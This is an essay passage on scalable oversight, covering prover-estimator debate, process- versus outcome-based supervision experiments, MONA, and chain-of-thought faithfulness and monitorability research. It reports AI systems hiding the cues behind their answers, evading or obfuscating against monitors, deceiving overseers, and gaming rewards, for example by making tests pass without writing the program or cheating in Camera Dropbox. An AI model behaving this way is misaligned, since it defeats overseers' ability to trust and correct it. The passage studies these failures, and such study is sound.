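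For example, suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, divides its possible factors into a thousand ranges, and asserts separately that each range contains no factor. A quick test can tell the honest debater that the number is not prime, so she knows at least one assertion is false. But to identify which one, she would have to find a factor, which can be far harder. The judge could also run the quick test here, but most disputes have no such test. If the judge accepts "there is a mistake somewhere" as a rebuttal, the dishonest debater can use it to defeat any long honest argument too.

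Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can assign each range a small chance of containing a factor. The dishonest prover cannot show that any estimate is wrong, because it doesn't know where the factors are either.

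They prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof assumes that the honest argument is stable, meaning that slightly wrong estimates for the smaller claims would not change the conclusion much. It also assumes that human judgement is right about the smallest questions and that training has produced AIs that play the game well. Stability is hard to achieve in a long plan. In the plan of 100 steps, lowering the confidence in each step from 100% to 99% lowers the confidence in the whole plan from 100% to 37%. A plan with backups for its uncertain steps would be more stable, so supervisors might have to accept only plans of that kind.

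### Where trustworthy checkers would come from

Developers would have to train AI assistants, and Yudkowsky thinks this brings back the original problem. In early 2025 he commented on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post by the safety researcher joshc about handing safety research over to AIs. He asked how developers get from humans who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones to the point where "we justifiably trust the AI to report honest good alignment takes". He wrote that people can use machine learning to train an AI to generate solutions if they can verify those solutions. If they cannot, he argued, the AI learns to exploit the flaws in their judgement.

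Yudkowsky's example was Open Philanthropy in 2020, which he thought expected AGI far too late. He imagined it holding essay contests to find its own mistakes, with judges who always gave the prize to someone who said the risk was even smaller than the judges believed. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to be reassuring. He said MIRI would face the same difficulty if it trained an AI on its own verdicts.

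In reply, joshc suggested that developers might train an AI to simulate a leading researcher working for three months. Copies of it would build and check a simulation of six months' work, and so on up to decades, so that each checker faced only a small change. Wentworth objected that some thinking has to happen in sequence, and that many short efforts cannot replace one long one. He added that Ought had tried roughly this experiment with people years before, and it had not worked at all. He also argued that a combination of safe parts is not necessarily safe. joshc agreed that the scheme was probably far from the best available, and said he had described it mainly to show how trust might survive several handovers.

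Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same difficulty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust with the job.

As the exchange went on, joshc moved closer to process-based supervision. He would train an AI to imitate the way people improve their opinions, rather than to repeat its developers' present opinions about alignment. He would then examine whether it appeared to respond to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable humans do. Supervisors could test this on questions whose answers they already know, but they cannot test a finished plan this way. His proposal required that the AI not be faking its good behaviour, and he regarded ensuring this as the main problem left for humans to solve.

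## Whether the visible steps are the AI's real reasoning, and what supervising them costs

Even supervisors who could judge every step of a plan would see only the steps the AI wrote down, and the AI might have chosen the plan for other reasons. Those reasons would not matter if the written argument proved the plan safe. But supervisors miss things, and an AI with something to hide can write an argument whose flaws they are likely to miss.

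Three of Yudkowsky's lethalities are reasons to expect a gap between an AI's words and its thinking. In lethality 32, he argues that words trace only the surface of human thought, and that nobody can put the rest into a dataset. He therefore thinks that training a powerful AI entirely to imitate human writing would be hard, and probably impossible. The exception would be an AI that contained what MIRI's text calls "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", and such an AI would not think the way it writes.

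Lethality 31 concerns an AI that understands its own situation. Such an AI can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, even about how clever it is, so people can't rely on its behaviour to learn about anything it wants to hide. According to lethality 27, penalising the bad thoughts that a detector finds during training can also produce bad thoughts that the detector misses. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *MONA* about training an AI against a monitor.

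Byrnes had a related complaint about the printouts in his lidar example. Developers can plan to collect printouts and train on them, but they can only hope that the printouts show all the thinking that matters, and Byrnes wanted "a plan, not a hope". He dropped this complaint against Karnofsky's version but kept a second objection about what the AI comes to want.

That objection is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations. An AI that wants its next step approved has to predict what the auditor will think. Because the auditor cares about the project's future, the AI will form expectations about that future, and these will correlate with approval. Byrnes thinks it will probably develop desires about the future as well. Step-by-step approval does not remove these desires, because they ordinarily help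 the AI pass the next audit. They would conflict with approval only in an unfamiliar situation, such as a real chance to take over, when correction would come too late. Karnofsky suggested that training on outcomes might be worse here. Byrnes allowed that it might, but did not think this made process-based supervision safe.

Christiano answered lethality 32 in the twentieth disagreement on his 2022 list. He thought it plausible, but far from obvious, that imitating human thoughts would not be enough to build powerful AI, and he gave roughly even odds that imitation would be economically competitive. He also pointed out that many methods lie between copying individual human reasoning steps and optimising only for results. This is a good reply to lethality 32, since developers can reward a step that no human would have thought of if people can see its merit. It does not answer lethality 31,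 because a deceptive AI can also produce good steps.

### Early experiments on process and outcome feedback

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of training on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems. Some versions learned only from whether the final answer was right. Others imitated human-written solutions or learned from people's judgements of each step.

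The two approaches gave wrong answers about equally often. Without further help, the outcome-trained model failed on 23.5% of the problems and the model that imitated human solutions failed on 22.3%. The researchers then asked human reviewers to look for mistakes in the steps of solutions that had reached the right answer. The reviewers found a wrong step in 12.4% of such solutions from the best model that had learned from final answers without imitating human solutions, and in 3.8% of those from the best process-based model.

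The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The first figure could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, and the second from 0.5% to 7.1%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to object. The difference is therefore less certain than it looks. A model that first imitated human solutions and then learned from final answers did about as well as the process-based one, at 3.7%, which fits Christiano's point about methods in between.

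Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and far more feedback in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral. They used the labels to train a reward model, which scores another model's work. It estimated the chance that each step was correct and multiplied the estimates to score the whole solution. For each test problem, a language model wrote many solutions and the reward model picked one. The chosen solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On more than 200 recent science and mathematics exam questions, the step-trained reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers.

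These two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the feedback differed. Process feedback again gave better results. They concluded that it carried a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also worked better. Their explanation was that step labels show the reward model where a mistake is, while a wrong final answer shows only that there is one somewhere.

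However, Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions to get high scores from the reward model, so it had no chance to learn which bad steps would score well, the failure that Yudkowsky and Ought both fear. Two months later, Byrnes accepted that process-based supervision might not hurt the performance of the AIs of the time, and might even help it, because they were poor at working things out for themselves. He expected it to hurt performance a great deal as they improved.

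Ought tested its own version on scientific papers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) started with a simple division of a task into steps and ran it. They then traced wrong answers through a record of the steps and split or rewrote the step at fault. After several rounds, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% at assessing whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about papers on language processing. They also cite an earlier finding that language models gave the wrong answer to about 40% of the composite questions whose parts they had all answered correctly.

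Reppert and colleagues decided which steps to repair by comparing the final results with correct answers. The people labelling steps for the two mathematics experiments could also see the correct answers. None of the three experiments tested a plan with unknown consequences, the case lethality 29 is about. The experiments are evidence that judging steps can make an AI more accurate and its mistakes easier to find. They measured whether the steps were correct, but a correct argument need not be the one that led the model to its answer.

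### MONA

MONA drops the requirement that the AI reveal its thinking. It is the formal version of Karnofsky's proposal, and Farquhar and colleagues, all of them at Google DeepMind, define it by changing one formula. Suppose that at step i an AI in situation sᵢ takes action aᵢ. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the largest value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed over all later steps j

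Here r is the reward for a step, E means the expected value, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. An action can therefore earn credit for what it makes possible twenty steps later, whether or not anybody understands how. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's opinion:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing the action's results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained this way has no incentive to influence later situations or later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present opinion. Byrnes had made the same point about the auditors.

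One test of MONA used a small game called Camera Dropbox. An AI moves around a grid and pushes boxes into a hole. It gets one point for each box and loses a hundredth of a point for each move. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the AI is meant to score only once, but it can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera and then scoring twice. A neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time and played as intended 7.7% of the time. A network trained with MONA never cheated and played as intended 99.9% of the time.

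The overseer in this game was perfect, because the researchers computed its forecasts from a player that already behaved as they wanted. When they made the forecasts less accurate, the AI often failed at the task unless its training also counted rewards from several steps ahead, and the more steps it counted, the more likely the AI was to cheat. The result supports the claim that MONA removes the incentive to tamper, but it has little bearing on lethality 30, where the overseer does not know what a good plan would look like.

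*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up experiment, shows that the results depend heavily on the overseer. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers that had learned from examples to tell intended play from cheating. In the best run the AI never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an AI that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He also ran most versions only once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiment. With longer training, the AI might have learned to play well or to cheat.

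Letting the overseer see results, which developers might do to make it more accurate, can bring back the undesired strategy. Farquhar and colleagues found this when they tried a form of it with language models. They had a frozen model finish the task after each step, and scored the step by the outcome. MONA therefore excludes several convenient ways of scoring steps automatically, and leaves developers with human judgement or with AI judges that predict results instead of observing them.

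MONA also cannot prevent bad behaviour that pays off within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Developers have to keep steps small enough to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues do not know how small that would be for a strongly superhuman AI. A MONA-trained AI would also be unlikely to discover AlphaGo's move 37. However, a lower training score does not always mean worse performance. In a programming experiment where the AI wrote some of the tests for its own code, the MONA-trained model scored lower than the comparison model in training but did better on tests the researchers had held back. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, but they think it may become necessary, though not sufficient, for much more capable ones.

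### How faithfully models report their reasoning

Ought's version, unlike MONA, needs the visible steps to be the AI's real reasoning. Since 2025 researchers have been able to study this in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a supervisor reading the chain of thought would have seen an argument for the answer but not the hint that had caused it.

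A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it could not plan a complicated crime that way. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When they made the undesired task hard enough that models had to reason in writing, the models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor without substantial help. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared leading models in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) and found most of them fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor. Models were usually easier to monitor when their chains of thought were longer.

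*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a similar argument. Its method, TIPS, trains a model to judge whether a solution's final answer is right, and rewards it only for that verdict. If the verdict depends on whether the solution's steps are valid, and the model cannot reach it without writing out its reasoning, then that reasoning must contain information about the steps. The model also gets better at checking steps, although nobody has labelled any. The argument implies that the information is somewhere in the text, but not that a person could read it.

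This is evidence against a strong reading of lethality 32, on which an AI's words would be nearly useless as a guide to its thinking, because present models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. The evidence is less reassuring about lethality 31. The models that struggle to hide their reasoning today are weaker than the AGI Yudkowsky has in mind, and a more capable model can do more without writing anything down.

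In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on chains of thought, so that these remain useful for monitoring. This conflicts with Ought's proposal that developers supervise the reasoning by training on it. A developer who follows OpenAI's advice reads the reasoning but trains the model on its results.

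### The race with outcome training

In 2022 Ought described process-based and outcome-based systems as being in a race, with process-based systems ahead because most software used little machine learning, and used it for small steps that people could understand, such as ranking search results. But Ought thought outcome-based systems might win, because developers can nearly always improve a system on any one measure by adjusting all its parts together. The parts then lose their separate meanings, as had happened in computer vision and language processing. Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system might protect itself by having one component review proposed changes and reject any that made the others harder to understand, though it admitted that this was a narrower path. A year later, Reppert and colleagues predicted that without better tools for building process-based systems, outcome-based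 training would "eventually crush" them on performance.

Outcome training has been the leading approach since 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes how researchers there trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but did not judge the reasoning itself. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

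The researchers had also tried rewarding individual steps, and reported three difficulties:

- In general reasoning it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. AI labels may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
- A model trained against a learned judge of steps ends up exploiting the judge's mistakes.

They still found such judges useful for picking the best of several finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had tested theirs. The favourable result of 2023 and the unfavourable one of 2025 are therefore compatible, because an otherwise reliable judge of steps can fail when a model is optimised against it.

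*VeriGate* (2026) also warns that models can raise their step scores without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a declared specification. This works where someone can write the specification. The same paper notes that for AI agents, which act in the world instead of solving mathematics problems, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. The step scores then depend on outcomes, which removes MONA's protection.

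DeepSeek did supervise the reasoning text to some extent. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, so for the released model, R1, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly worse at its tasks, a small, measured example of the loss in performance Byrnes had predicted. When they trained R1 to be helpful, they scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but they scored the reasoning as well when training it to be harmless.

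Models like R1 therefore belong near WebGPT on Ought's spectrum, with readable steps that training mainly rewards for the answers they lead to.

Systems trained on outcomes do game their scores, as Ought expected. Baker and colleagues found that a reasoning model in training on programming tasks had learned to make the tests pass without writing the program they were meant to check. It often stated this intention in its chain of thought. According to Farquhar and colleagues, developers mostly deal with such behaviour by noticing it and changing the reward, which works only as long as somebody can notice it.

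Christiano warned in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that AI systems might learn to look good by the available measures without being good. In 2022, Ought thought this problem was less prominent than it would become, because AI systems were not yet good at gaming their metrics.
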